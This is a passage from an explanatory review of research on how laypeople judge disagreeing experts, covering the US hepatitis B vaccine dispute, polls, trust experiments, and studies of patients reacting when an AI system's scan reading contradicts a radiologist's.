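Participants did not distinguish self-interest from personal values, or methods from competence, as causes of disagreement between experts. But two skilled researchers can choose different methods without either making a mistake, and a doctor can care more about avoiding nerve damage than about relieving pain without being corrupt. A patient who doesn't make these distinctions could mistake an honest disagreement between her doctors for bias or poor skill.

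In a second study, 373 people rated a shorter list of 17 causes after reading about dietary salt or nanotechnology. Salt is the closest of the five topics to ordinary medical advice. For salt, the three groups of causes had similar average ratings, with 3.42 for process and competence, 3.37 for interests and values, and 3.28 for complexity. People who rated one group of causes as common also tended to rate the other two as common, with correlations between .55 and .59. Some may have been expressing a general view of scientists more than diagnosing the dispute.

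Studies conflict on how education affects people's explanations for expert disputes. Dieckmann and Johnson describe an earlier US study in which more educated or cognitively able people tended to blame complexity and bias, while others tended to blame incompetence. In a Finnish study of disputes over food additives, educated people tended to blame self-interest, and less educated people the general difficulty of gaining scientific knowledge. But education made no significant difference in either of the 2019 studies. In the second, people with more factual knowledge of science were less likely to blame complexity for the dispute about salt but more likely to blame it for the one about nanotechnology. This would make sense if they saw salt as the simpler question.

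Attitudes predicted people's explanations somewhat better than knowledge did. In the salt dispute, people who found science less credible were more likely to blame interests and values. Conservatives and people inclined to believe conspiracy theories found science less credible on average. But together, the factors the researchers measured explained only 6% to 14% of the variation in people's ratings of the causes. So a patient's education or politics would be a poor guide to how she explains a particular disagreement.

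Who is disagreeing can also change how people explain the dispute. Dieckmann and Johnson cite German research on disputes over medicine and climate change, in which highly educated participants mostly blamed the research process and the complexity of the topic. When one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university, participants put more weight on motives and, in the medical dispute, on competence too. Anna might reason the same way if one of her doctors worked for a private clinic.

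How people explain expert disagreement also depends on the subject. In *Why do experts disagree?*, Thomm, Bromme and Barzilai (2017) asked 184 university students to explain one controversy in biology and another in history. Complexity was a popular explanation for both, but for biology the students also cited research methods, and for history they cited the researchers' motives and backgrounds. Their answers were also related to their beliefs about knowledge. An absolutist thinks one of the experts must be right, and a multiplist thinks nobody can say which. An evaluativist accepts that knowledge is uncertain but thinks people can still judge some claims to be better than others. A multiplist in Anna's place would have the least reason of the three to investigate her doctors.

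### Trusting experts, but different ones

People who agree that experts deserve trust can also disagree about who the experts are. For *Manifestation of Health Denialism in Attitudes toward COVID-19 Vaccination* (2023), Młoźniak, Zwierczyk and colleagues interviewed 50 people in Poland between November 2022 and March 2023, classing 28 as vaccinated, 18 as unvaccinated and 4 as hesitant. Interviewees in all three groups named experts as the source they trusted most.

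Most of them judged experts by education and affiliation, and mentioned virologists, state institutions and the World Health Organization. Interviewees who strongly denied the official account of the pandemic also wanted qualified people, but they named foreign professors and doctors who did not appear in the mainstream media. One wanted to hear only from medics who weren't paid by certain interests. These interviewees were applying two of Goldman's criteria, credentials and freedom from interests, but arriving at different experts. This fits Levy's view that such criteria mainly extend the trust a person already has.

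Some interviewees seem to have reached a conclusion before deciding which doctors to trust. One unvaccinated person believed in "Germanic medicine", an alternative doctrine that traces diseases to unresolved personal conflicts. This person would consult a doctor about vaccinating a child if the doctor knew about "new discoveries", but would not trust one who thought only that people needed vaccines to protect them against viruses. Another interviewee, who believed that stress had caused his infection, was pleased when his doctor prescribed rest and water and no medicine. Neither was really deferring, because they would have stopped trusting a doctor who disagreed with them rather than change their minds.

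Another interviewee had a doctor in the family and accepted the doctor's yes or no about a treatment without wondering why. This is full deference, though the relative may have known little about virology. Others trusted doctors who had listened to them and taken care of them, which is close to what Hendriks and colleagues call benevolence.

The interviews do not show that everyone trusts experts of some kind. Some members of the most conspiratorial subgroup said they did not believe doctors. Participants may also have been more willing to speak well of expertise because university researchers were interviewing them. Eleven people declined to take part, including three who held strong denialist views and distrusted the university, so the sample may have missed the people most likely to reject experts altogether.

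### The US dispute over hepatitis B vaccination

In the Polish interviews, the refusers' experts were outside the official institutions. In the United States, official and professional bodies have since given opposite advice about childhood vaccines, including the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. Hepatitis B is a viral liver infection that is most likely to become chronic in people who catch it as babies.

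From 1991, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating every medically stable baby against hepatitis B at birth. On 5 December 2025, the CDC's outside vaccine advisory committee voted 8 to 3 to drop the universal recommendation (Montero, 2025, *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine*). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, had appointed all the committee's members. According to *Hepatitis B Vaccination at Birth*, the committee advised that if a mother tests negative for the virus, parents should decide with a health professional whether and when to vaccinate. It advised parents who don't vaccinate at birth to wait until the baby is at least two months old.

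The CDC adopted the change that month. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Hep B Vaccination Rates Decline Nationally, Mirroring Texas Trends*, the agency updated the childhood schedule on 5 January 2026 and moved all hepatitis B doses from a universal recommendation to "shared clinical decision-making". It kept its recommendation for certain high-risk groups, including babies whose mothers have the virus or don't know whether they have it.

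Kennedy has argued that most infants are not at risk of hepatitis B infection. Doctors who defend the birth dose reply that a mother's test can miss an infection and that a baby can catch the virus from other people in the household. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although public overwhelmingly supports hepatitis B vaccine for a newborn* (2025) mentions a review of more than 400 studies that found no evidence to justify delaying the dose.

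The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body for US paediatricians, continued to advise that every newborn get the vaccine within 24 hours. It argued that doctors should not use shared decision-making for a safe vaccine with clear benefits for all newborns. Doctors generally reserve that approach for choices in which the best option depends on the patient, for example on whether a family wants more children. A parent has no special knowledge of how often a blood test misses an infection, so leaving the choice open gives her more responsibility without making her better able to judge.

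Other medical bodies mostly sided with the AAP. A dozen major health and medical organisations endorsed its 2026 schedule, and the CDC had no new safety data behind its own update, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *AAP childhood vaccine schedule drives debate about safety and necessity*. Many doctors and several health departments also announced that they would keep following the AAP, according to *Pediatricians reject CDC advisers’ guidance, plan to continue vaccinating all newborns*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. A parent who takes the CDC's advice to talk to her doctor is therefore quite likely to hear the AAP's recommendation.

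The federal position on childhood vaccines kept changing in 2026. The AAP and other groups had sued Kennedy and his department, arguing that they broke the law on how federal agencies make decisions. In March a judge temporarily blocked the schedule changes (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). In August President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children (Law360, *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). In October appeal judges questioned the legal basis of the court order that had suspended Kennedy's committee appointments. A parent who wanted to follow federal advice would have had to check which version was current.

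### Which side people say they would take

Shortly before the hepatitis B vote, the CDC had also changed its web page on autism and vaccines. It had previously stated that studies had shown no link, but now stated that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. Several medical bodies condemned the change, including the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, which pointed to decades of studies that found no link.

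The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania polled a nationally representative sample of 1,006 adults online from 21 to 24 November 2025, just after the change. It asked whose recommendation they would be more likely to accept if the AMA and the CDC conflicted on the safety of a vaccine. In February 2026 the center asked a different sample of 1,650 adults a similar question and added one on hepatitis B (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The margins of error for the full samples were about 3.5 percentage points. The table gives percentages, and the party figures for "not sure" are what remains after the other answers.

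| Question and group | AMA or AAP | CDC | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety, November 2025 (AMA) | 35 | 16 | 21 | 27 |
| Democrats | 43 | 18 | 8 | about 31 |
| Republicans | 31 | 13 | 32 | about 24 |
| Independents and others | 31 | 18 | 23 | about 28 |
| Vaccine safety, February 2026 (AMA) | 34 | 15 | 17 | 34 |
| Hepatitis B for newborns, February 2026 (AAP) | 42 | 11 | 16 | 32 |

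On hepatitis B, the 53% of respondents who took a side chose the AAP over the CDC by nearly 4 to 1. But 48% chose neither or were unsure, more than chose the AAP. Annenberg released the February results without a party breakdown for either question.

In November, Republicans preferred the AMA to the CDC by more than 2 to 1, although a Republican administration ran the CDC. This doesn't fit a simple story in which people follow whoever runs the government. The parties differed more in how often they rejected both bodies, which 32% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats did.

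Republicans also didn't just pick the body that agreed with them. In the same poll, 48% of them said the CDC's new statement on autism was closer to their own view and 33% preferred the old one, but only 13% would have accepted the CDC's recommendation over the AMA's. This may be because many respondents did not know the CDC's position. Half of the whole sample were unsure which statement was on its website, and 19% wrongly thought the old one was still there.

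Adults under 30 were an exception to the general preference for the AMA. Among them, 24% favoured the CDC and 19% the AMA, a difference that could be due to chance, while people aged 65 and over favoured the AMA by 50% to 13%. Adults under 30 were also the age group most likely to think that vaccines have no link to autism. Some of them may have chosen the CDC because they remembered its earlier advice.

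The February questions allow for the same confusion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Government vs Non-Government Organizations Comparison Items* (2026) shows that respondents heard the names of the two bodies and the subject of their disagreement, but not what either recommended. CIDRAP's *Three-fourths of Americans support hepatitis B vaccine for newborns, poll finds* describes an earlier Annenberg poll of 1,637 adults, taken in late November 2025. In that poll, 77% favoured the vaccine for newborns but only 35% favoured giving it at birth, even though one of the questions mentioned that the CDC then recommended this. So some people who said they would accept the AAP's recommendation may not have known what it was, or may not have liked it.

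Later polling shows the same pattern. In an Axios/Ipsos poll from early March 2026, before the judge blocked the schedule changes, 35% had more confidence in the AAP's guidelines and 8% in the CDC's, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026). Trust in federal advice on childhood vaccines had fallen from 71% in June 2025 to 60%. Scientific American's *Americans’ trust in federal vaccine recommendations declines markedly under Trump* reports that the fall was steepest among Democrats, from 81% to 66%, though Republicans and independents also lost trust.

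### Confidence in a source and choice between sources

In the February poll, 59% of adults were confident that the CDC was giving trustworthy information about the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, but only 15% would have sided with it against the AMA. Someone can trust both bodies but trust the AMA more, so a trust rating for one source is a poor guide to what people will do when another contradicts it.

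Trust ratings also depend on the question. *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* (Hamel and Kearney, 2026) reports a January 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which less than half of adults had confidence in federal health agencies to make recommendations for childhood vaccines. The Axios/Ipsos figure less than two months later was 60%. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because a respondent who trusts the current advice might still doubt that the agencies will do their job properly.

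The polls can't show how much of the preference for the AMA and the AAP rests on expertise. Respondents may think doctors' organisations know more about vaccines, may think Kennedy has damaged the CDC, or may just dislike the administration. Some results suggest politics plays a part. In February 2026, 67% of adults were confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies, compared with 43% for the agencies' leaders. Confidence in the CDC also dropped from 76% to 67% between February 2024 and February 2025. Kennedy took office only at the end of that period, so his later changes to the vaccine schedule can't explain the drop.

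Other answers suggest a wider preference for professional bodies over government ones. On safe alcohol use, 32% trusted the AMA most, 14% the federal alcohol research institute and 9% the CDC. When Annenberg asked about a disagreement over the causes of climate change, 30% chose the National Academy of Sciences and 14% the Environmental Protection Agency. But the same administration ran all of these federal agencies, so we can't tell from these answers whether people distrusted government in general or just that administration. Experiments can test this better by attributing the same advice to advisers with different politics or interests.

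### Conflict among experts and trust in one's own doctor

More people trust their own doctor than trust either side of the vaccine dispute. In Annenberg's February poll, 86% were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other primary care provider was giving trustworthy information about public health, compared with 77% for the AAP and 60% for the CDC. Among 1,002 parents surveyed in the state of Georgia in late 2025, 93% had at least some trust in their child's doctor, and about two thirds had a great deal (Emory Rollins School of Public Health, 2026).

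A larger survey suggests that this trust may hold up even among people who see a lot of disagreement between experts. In 2022, the US National Cancer Institute asked 5,842 adults how often expert health recommendations seemed to conflict, and how much they would trust information about cancer from doctors, scientists and government health agencies. In an analysis of the responses, 95% had "some" or "a lot" of trust in doctors, 84% in scientists and 70% in government agencies.

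Among people who thought expert recommendations often conflicted, 61% had high trust in government agencies, compared with 82% of those who thought recommendations rarely or never conflicted. Trust in scientists differed much less between the two groups (83% versus 87%), and trust in doctors did not differ significantly.

After adjustment for age, sex, race, education, income and views on social media, people who saw little conflict had 2.86 times the odds of high trust in government agencies. Odds are the number of people with high trust divided by the number without it, so 82% gives odds of about 4.6 to 1 and 61% gives about 1.6 to 1. The odds are nearly three times as high, although the share of people with high trust is only about a third higher.

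The survey can't show that conflict reduced trust, because it measured both at the same time. People who already distrusted the government may have been quicker to notice contradictions in its advice, or to remember them. The year also matters, since by 2022 Americans had lived through two years of changing advice about COVID-19.

Trust in doctors may have looked steady partly because a patient whose trust slipped from "a lot" to "some" would still count as having high trust. The question about conflict also covered experts in general, so respondents may have thought of agencies and scientists in the news. The survey did not include conflicts between a patient's own doctors, which is the situation Anna faces.

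### What parents did

Vaccination records avoid the problems of hypothetical questions, but the available ones mostly cover the period before the dispute. CIDRAP's *Birth-dose hepatitis B vaccination rates plunged more than 10 percentage points* describes a study of electronic health records for more than 12.4 million US newborns, up to September 2025. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the share who received the hepatitis B vaccine at birth rose from 67.5% in January 2017 to 83.5% in February 2023, then fell to 73.2% by August 2025. Since July 2023, vaccination had been significantly below the level the researchers projected from the earlier trend.

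The CDC and the AAP both recommended the birth dose throughout this period, so disagreement between them over the vaccine can't have caused the fall, though arguments about other vaccines may have contributed. Because rates fell while the two agreed, renewed agreement might not be enough to reverse the trend. HCPLive (2026) notes that the data predate the policy changes, and the study's lead author, Joshua Rothman, warned that rates may decline further. If they do, it will be hard to tell how many parents chose the CDC over the AAP, because some will have skipped the dose as part of a decline that began years earlier, and others may have skipped it because their hospital no longer offered it routinely.

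The records also differ from what parents report. In the KFF and Washington Post survey that Montero describes, only 9% of parents said they had skipped the hepatitis B vaccine for their children entirely (5%) or delayed a dose (4%). By August 2025, about 27% of newborns in the hospital records had not received it at birth. The two figures measure different things, because the survey probably included parents of older children, born when vaccination rates were different. Some parents may also not count a first dose a few weeks after birth as a delay, or may not remember exactly when their child had it.

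## Experiments on which human expert people believe

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a single source cue. Researchers vary that cue and keep the rest of the adviser's description the same. If they assign the versions at random, any difference between the groups' answers should come from the cue or from chance.

Psychologists often report such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Suppose one group rates a qualified expert and another rates an unqualified one. If d is 0.2, a random member of the first group will give a higher rating than a random member of the second about 56% of the time. If d is 0.8, this rises to about 71%.

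### Relevant expertise and vested interests

Goldman's list includes credentials and interests, and researchers can vary both in a single sentence. In the experiments reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read 16 invented news articles of about 50 words each. In every article, a scientist made a claim and another professor called it debatable. The critic's field was either relevant to the claim or not, and the critic either had a stake in the matter or didn't (a 2 × 2 design). For example, one critic was either an evolutionary ecologist or a microbiologist, and another worked either for a university or for a maker of weight-loss pills. Each participant saw all four combinations, attached to different claims, and rated from 0 to 10 how trustworthy the original scientist was and how far they believed the claim.

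Among 105 psychology students, average trust in a scientist whose claims were criticized was 6.54 when the critic came from an unrelated field and 5.83 when the critic was a relevant expert (d = 0.39). The critic's conflict of interest mattered less, with average trust at 6.32 when the critic had one and 6.05 when the critic did not (d = 0.15). The pattern was similar for belief in the scientist's claims (d = 0.32 for expertise and 0.21 for conflict of interest).

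The researchers repeated the experiment with 110 people of 22 nationalities and with 105 Australians. The critic's expertise again affected trust in the original scientist (d = 0.26 and 0.27), but the conflict of interest had no significant overall effect on trust or belief in either group. In all three experiments, only people who did better on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning trusted the scientist more or less depending on the critic's field.

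The Australian participants also rated how trustworthy the critics were. A critic from an unrelated field scored 3.39, compared with 5.52 for a relevant expert (d = 0.93), and a conflict of interest lowered the score from 4.95 to 3.96 (d = 0.40). But the critic's conflict of interest didn't make participants trust the criticized scientist any more. Even the critic's lack of expertise, which lowered trust in the critic by 2.13 points, raised trust in the scientist by only 0.50. If patients react in the same way, learning that the surgeon earns more by operating would make Anna trust the surgeon less, without giving her more confidence in the doctor who advises waiting.

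These articles covered neutral science, such as how high a species of bird flies on moonlit nights, and the participants had no personal stake in the answers. Patients may pay more attention to a doctor's interests, or may be too worried to think about them. Every article included a critic, so the experiments can't show how much the dispute itself reduced trust in the scientists.

### Credentials against political agreement

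Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, first asked 208 US adults which attributes help show whether someone is an expert on nutrition, skincare, stock investments, abortion, homelessness or police brutality. Participants rated qualities such as personal experience, intelligence and moral character highest, followed by formal credentials. They rated the expert's political preferences low.

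The researchers then tested what affected trust. They wrote short biographies of invented experts on the same six topics, varied seven attributes independently, and showed the biographies to 498 people. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each attribute counts when an expert is strong in some respects and weak in others. The table gives the average increase in trust for six of the attributes, in standard deviations. The seventh, gender, affected trust mainly when the topic was abortion.

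| Attribute in the biography | Increase in trust |
|---|---|
| Many years of research on the topic | 0.54 |
| A relevant degree | 0.53 |
| Recognition from other experts | 0.41 |
| Personal experience of the topic | 0.16 |
| A degree from an Ivy League university | 0.11 |
| Recognition from the public | 0.09 |

Participants relied most on the three attributes that are most informative about what a person knows. Personal experience, which people in the earlier study rated among the most relevant attributes, counted less than a third as much as a relevant degree. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the interviews in which people list how they would check an expert.

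None of these biographies mentioned what the expert thought about the topic. In a third experiment, 1,776 people, roughly half pro-choice and half pro-life, read about someone who had written a best-selling book on abortion. In some versions the author had studied medicine and done research ever since. In others the author had studied mechanical engineering, worked for ten years at a consulting company and started researching abortion only three years before the book. The author agreed with the participant about abortion, disagreed, or had no stated view.

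On a seven-point scale, participants trusted an engineer who agreed with them (5.05) about as much as a medical researcher whose views they didn't know (4.92). They trusted a medical researcher who disagreed with them (4.01) about as much as an engineer whose views they didn't know (3.98). The author's views accounted for about 19.5% of the variation in trust, and the author's qualifications for about 7.5%. The bias toward people who agreed with them was similar on both sides of the issue, and stronger among participants who were more confident in their view or held it as a moral conviction.

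Political views affected trust more than credentials did, partly because of what the researchers compared. When the author's views were unknown, participants trusted the medical researcher 0.94 points more than the engineer. Agreement raised trust in the engineer by 1.07 points, and disagreement lowered trust in the medical researcher by 0.91 points. These three effects are about the same size, but the comparison of views covers two steps, from disagreement to unknown and from unknown to agreement, while the comparison of credentials covers only one.

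Some of the preference for like-minded experts may also be reasonable. Participants rated whether they would trust the person's "opinion" on abortion, which is partly a moral question, and a medical degree gives no special authority on moral questions. In Duijf's model, an adviser who wants different things from you can give you bad advice no matter how competent they are.

Disagreement can count against an expert on purely factual questions too. Suppose Anna is 90% sure of some medical claim and meets a doctor who, for all she knows, is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). The chance that the doctor is good rises from 50% to 62% if the doctor agrees with her, and falls to 26% if the doctor disagrees. This reasoning is valid, so any mistake lies in her initial 90% confidence. It would also explain why the more confident participants reacted more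 strongly to the author's views.

Participants also rated the author's academic background as more relevant when the author agreed with them. This is harder to defend, because a degree in mechanical engineering has the same bearing on abortion whatever the engineer believes. Agreement affected these ratings much less than it affected trust. Güngör and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of someone improves people's judgement of that person's specific qualities. In UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*, Güngör argues that people still value expertise but look for experts who already agree with them.

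Political agreement also affects judgements where shared values shouldn't matter. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that participants thought politically like-minded people were better at tasks unrelated to politics, and turned to them for information even when others were more accurate. A patient who knew how her surgeon voted might make the same mistake, though most patients probably don't know their surgeon's politics.

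People who distrust experts in general still seem to respond to the quality of what an expert says. *Do Populists Listen to Expertise* reports experiments in which over 7,500 people in five countries received expert advice. People with populist views accepted the advice less often, but stronger arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded others. Almost all of their reluctance was associated with judging the advice badly reasoned or politically biased. Dolan (2025), in *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*, describes a US experiment in which people thought a scientific claim somewhat more accurate if it came from a specific expert. The effect was clearest among conservatives, who trusted experts less overall.

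### What most experts think

Levy considers agreement among experts one of the more useful cues for a layperson, and people do seem to use it. Johnson (2023) told participants how two disagreeing groups of scientists compared on three of seven cues, then asked which group they believed. The most influential cues were which side had the majority, whether other researchers had replicated the findings, how good the information was and how experienced the scientists were. Where the scientists worked or had earned their degrees mattered less. People who distrusted scientists in general relied somewhat less on the most influential cues.

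The cues influenced people most in a dispute about dark matter and least in one about marijuana, the topic closer to medicine. Prior attitudes made almost no difference to how people used the cues, so existing opinions about marijuana probably don't explain why the cues had less influence there.

In *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists*, Johnson asked Americans to rate 22 cues on reliability, among other things. Experience, research quality and credentials got the highest ratings, so people may rely on the majority more than their own ratings would suggest. Relying on the majority is sensible if the scientists reached their conclusions independently, but of the seven cues in the choice experiment, only replication would have helped participants find out whether they had.

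Three other studies examined which sources laypeople choose to read about conditions such as heart disease, cancer and COVID-19. The researchers gave participants a reason to pick the sources they really wanted. Participants preferred physicians and scientists to celebrities and politicians, and they preferred the consensus of a group, such as a professional society, to one person's opinion. These preferences were strongest for conditions that concerned them personally, but they also held for COVID-19. Anna's choice is much harder than one between a physician and a celebrity.

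*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a Czech trial that tested whether information about a consensus can change what people do. The researchers first surveyed doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country has to join. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the approved COVID-19 vaccines. Only 24% of the doctors contacted took part, but their answers seem to have been representative, because 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated voluntarily.

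The researchers then asked 2,101 adults to guess what share of doctors trusted the vaccines. The average guess was 61% and the most common was 50%, so many people wrongly thought the profession was deeply divided. The researchers suspect this is partly because journalists give both sides of an argument equal time.

On 15 March 2021, when few Czechs had received the vaccine, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of these adults charts of the doctors' real answers. The other half received no information about the survey. The researchers kept questioning both groups until the end of November.

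From July, when any adult could get the vaccine, about 70–75% of the uninformed group had received at least one dose. In the planned analysis, the rate was 3.5 percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts. The p-value implies a plausible range of about 0.5 to 6.5 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Also adjusting for chance differences between the groups, such as how many people had already been vaccinated in March, raised the estimate to 4.4 points. The difference lasted until the trial ended. Participants reported their own vaccinations, but when a separate company asked them again, only two contradicted their earlier report of being vaccinated.

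How the charts worked is less clear. Two weeks after seeing them, participants' estimates of the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines were only 5 points higher than the uninformed group's, although the average guess had been 28 points too low. It would be surprising if such a small change in belief raised vaccination by nearly as much. People may have forgotten the figure but remembered that doctors were in favour. The charts also showed that 95% of doctors intended to recommend the vaccine to patients, so participants may have been responding to a recommendation as much as to agreement among experts.

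Other experiments on consensus have had mixed results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* found that telling people about medical agreement improved their attitudes to vaccination and reduced belief in a link with autism, though the US sample was fairly small and unrepresentative. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception* reports studies from December 2021, in which people who thought scientists agreed were more likely to support vaccination, but it found no evidence that this perception caused their support. One reason may be that the vaccine had by then been available in many countries for months, and people who were still unvaccinated may have made up their minds, whereas most of the Czech participants saw the charts before they could get vaccinated.

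Consensus is of limited use to Anna. It would help her to know if most spinal surgeons favoured an early operation for patients like her, but her two doctors may disagree because the profession is divided.

### The treatment a doctor recommends

Anna's surgeon wants to operate and her other doctor wants to wait, and this difference may itself affect which of them seems more expert. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Physicians' Treatment Recommendations on Their Epistemic Authority* (2016), 631 participants read about a person with a medical problem visiting a surgeon, an orthopaedist or a dentist. Depending on the version, the practitioner advised against treatment, advised waiting, or recommended a minor, moderate or major procedure. The researchers also varied the practitioner's experience.

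Participants granted more epistemic authority to practitioners who recommended a procedure. The researchers call this the medical expertise bias, which they base on the assumption that patients expect doctors to advocate active treatment. Each participant saw only one recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when one doctor recommends an operation and another advises against it. It also measured how participants rated the practitioner, not whether they would have had the procedure.

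If patients like Anna share this bias, it could mislead them in two ways. First, the right treatment depends on the patient's condition, so a doctor who advises waiting may have examined her just as carefully and know just as much as one who advises surgery. Second, a surgeon who tends to recommend operations is more reliable when advising against one, as in the earlier example, but a patient with this bias would find the surgeon less authoritative in that case. Researchers have found a similar penalty for radiologists who advise less testing than an AI system does.

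### Advisers who leave the choice to the patient

People can also think less of a doctor who makes no recommendation. Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020), in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, compared two kinds of adviser in six experiments with 3,867 participants. Both explained the risks and benefits and said or implied that neither option was objectively better. One then recommended an option, while the other told the person to decide. The researchers call the recommendation "paternalistic", but the person was free to ignore it.

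In the first experiment, 196 people imagined a hard choice between two medical procedures. On a seven-point scale, they rated a doctor who made a recommendation as more competent than one who didn't (5.08 against 4.68) and more helpful (4.58 against 4.04), with a d of about 0.35 for both differences. They considered the two doctors equally ethical. The researchers randomly chose which procedure the doctor recommended, so the content of the advice can't explain the higher ratings.

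In a later experiment, some participants compared both doctors directly, and 67.5% chose the one who made a recommendation. In another, the preference held whether or not the patient had asked what to do. People also preferred advisers who made a recommendation about pensions or about giving a presentation at work, although in the work example they thought the two advisers were equally competent.

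A doctor might leave the choice to the patient but still help them a lot in making it. To test this, the researchers had some advisers describe similar cases and what other people had chosen in them. The table shows how helpful 806 participants found each adviser in a medical or financial decision.

| Adviser | Without extra guidance | With extra guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the choice to the person | 4.31 | 5.25 |
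| Recommends an option | 5.07 | 5.63 |

When both advisers gave the extra guidance, participants still preferred the one who recommended an option, but the gap shrank from 0.76 to 0.38. An adviser who gave guidance but left the choice open scored slightly higher than one who recommended an option without guidance. So doctors who don't want to steer a patient can make up for much of the lost goodwill by spending more time on the decision.

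The last experiment used real but tiny stakes instead of imagined illness. Participants chose which of two raffles to enter, received advice from a fictitious expert and decided how much to pay the expert, up to 10 cents. Overall, experts who recommended a raffle did no better than experts who left the choice open. They did better only among people who found the choice difficult, and sometimes did worse among people who found it easy. A patient who already knows what she wants may therefore prefer an expert who lets her decide.

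Doctors don't seem to expect this preference. When Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians which approach would make them look more competent to a patient, 56% chose withholding their opinion, which is not significantly different from an even split.

These results point to a problem for patients whose doctors disagree. Suppose Anna sees a third doctor, who tells her that the trials are inconclusive and that the right choice depends on how she feels about pain and risk. This may well be the most accurate advice she has received. But people think least of an adviser who won't choose for them when the decision is very hard, as it is for Anna, so she might conclude that the third doctor knows less than the other two.

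### Why some experiments find good judgement and others find politics

In the conjoint experiment, people relied on the cues a philosopher would recommend, but in the abortion experiment, political agreement outweighed those cues. The same researchers ran both, so differences between research teams can't explain the results. But only the abortion experiment let participants learn the expert's opinion on a question they had already answered for themselves. They still used credentials. The medical researcher had about the same advantage over the engineer whatever their views, and political agreement had an additional effect.

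The topic probably matters a good deal. Güngör and colleagues chose abortion because most people already had opinions about it, and they expect expertise to matter more on questions outside the culture wars. Few people have a political position on spinal surgery, for example. Even a politicized disease doesn't always divide people by party, since people chose expert sources on COVID-19, and in Annenberg's November poll both parties preferred the AMA to the CDC. But nobody in those studies learned an individual doctor's politics, so the results don't show that people would favor credentials over politics if they knew both.

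Stakes are a less certain explanation. People choosing what to read about their own illness have a reason to care about accuracy, whereas participants in an experiment lose nothing by trusting the wrong author. The stronger preference for experts on conditions of personal concern supports this. But Güngör and colleagues cite research finding that Republicans trusted public health guidance less during the COVID-19 pandemic and died at higher rates as a result. People who don't believe they are in danger may not favor experts even when the stakes are high.

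The results also depend on what researchers measure. In a French experiment, 1,984 people read about a new, approved cancer vaccine or heart test and were asked to assume it was safe and effective. They then read a hostile, neutral or favourable comment on it from a journalist, a doctor or the medical community. Participants trusted the medical community most and the journalist least, but on average the commentator's expertise made no significant difference to their opinion of the product or whether they would use it.

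Participants may still have taken expertise into account. A doctor's favourable comment should raise ratings more than a journalist's, and a doctor's hostile comment should lower them more, so the two effects could cancel out. A better test is whether the gap between responses to favourable and hostile comments grows with the commentator's expertise. The gap in people's opinion of the product did not grow significantly, but comments made a clear difference to their willingness to use it only when they came from the medical community. So people may rate a journalist as less trustworthy than a doctor and still let the journalist influence their opinion about as much. Participants were mostly young, well-educated women who had volunteered online, and the decision was imaginary.

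Trust ratings can therefore overstate how much a cue affects what people end up believing. Only the Czech trial followed people through to a real medical decision, and its advice came from thousands of doctors who mostly agreed. None of the experiments gave real patients conflicting advice from two equally qualified doctors and recorded which advice they followed. The doctors advising Anna have equal credentials, and she probably doesn't know their politics, so the remaining cues are the surgeon's financial interest, which would count against the surgeon, and the recommendation to operate, which would count in the surgeon's favour. The experiments measured the effects of these cues in different ways and on different topics, so they can't show which would matter more to her.

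## Experiments in which an AI system agrees or disagrees with the doctor

Several research teams have shown people contradictory advice about the same patient from a doctor and an AI system, then asked them to rate the doctor. In a few studies, participants also chose what to do next.

### A lung scan with two readings

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Everyone read a report describing a nodule, a small lump in the lung that may be cancer. In the milder reading, the nodule measured 7 mm, the chance of cancer was 1–2%, and the advice was to repeat the scan in six months. In the more worrying reading, the nodule measured 9 mm, the chance of cancer was 5–15%, and the advice was to have an immediate PET-CT, another type of scan.

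The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations in the table. Participants then rated the radiologist and chose which scan they would have. The paper gives the number who followed the radiologist's advice, and the last column is calculated from those numbers.

| Radiologist's advice | AI system's advice | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) | Chose immediate imaging |
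|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No AI system | 4.57 | 7.45 | 153 of 413 (37.0%) |
| Wait | Wait | 4.55 | 7.55 | 147 of 401 (36.7%) |
| Wait | Scan now | 4.01 | 6.82 | 200 of 384 (52.1%) |
| Scan now | Wait | 4.63 | 7.58 | 263 of 408 (64.5%) |

Agreement with the radiologist fell only when the AI system advised more testing than the radiologist did.

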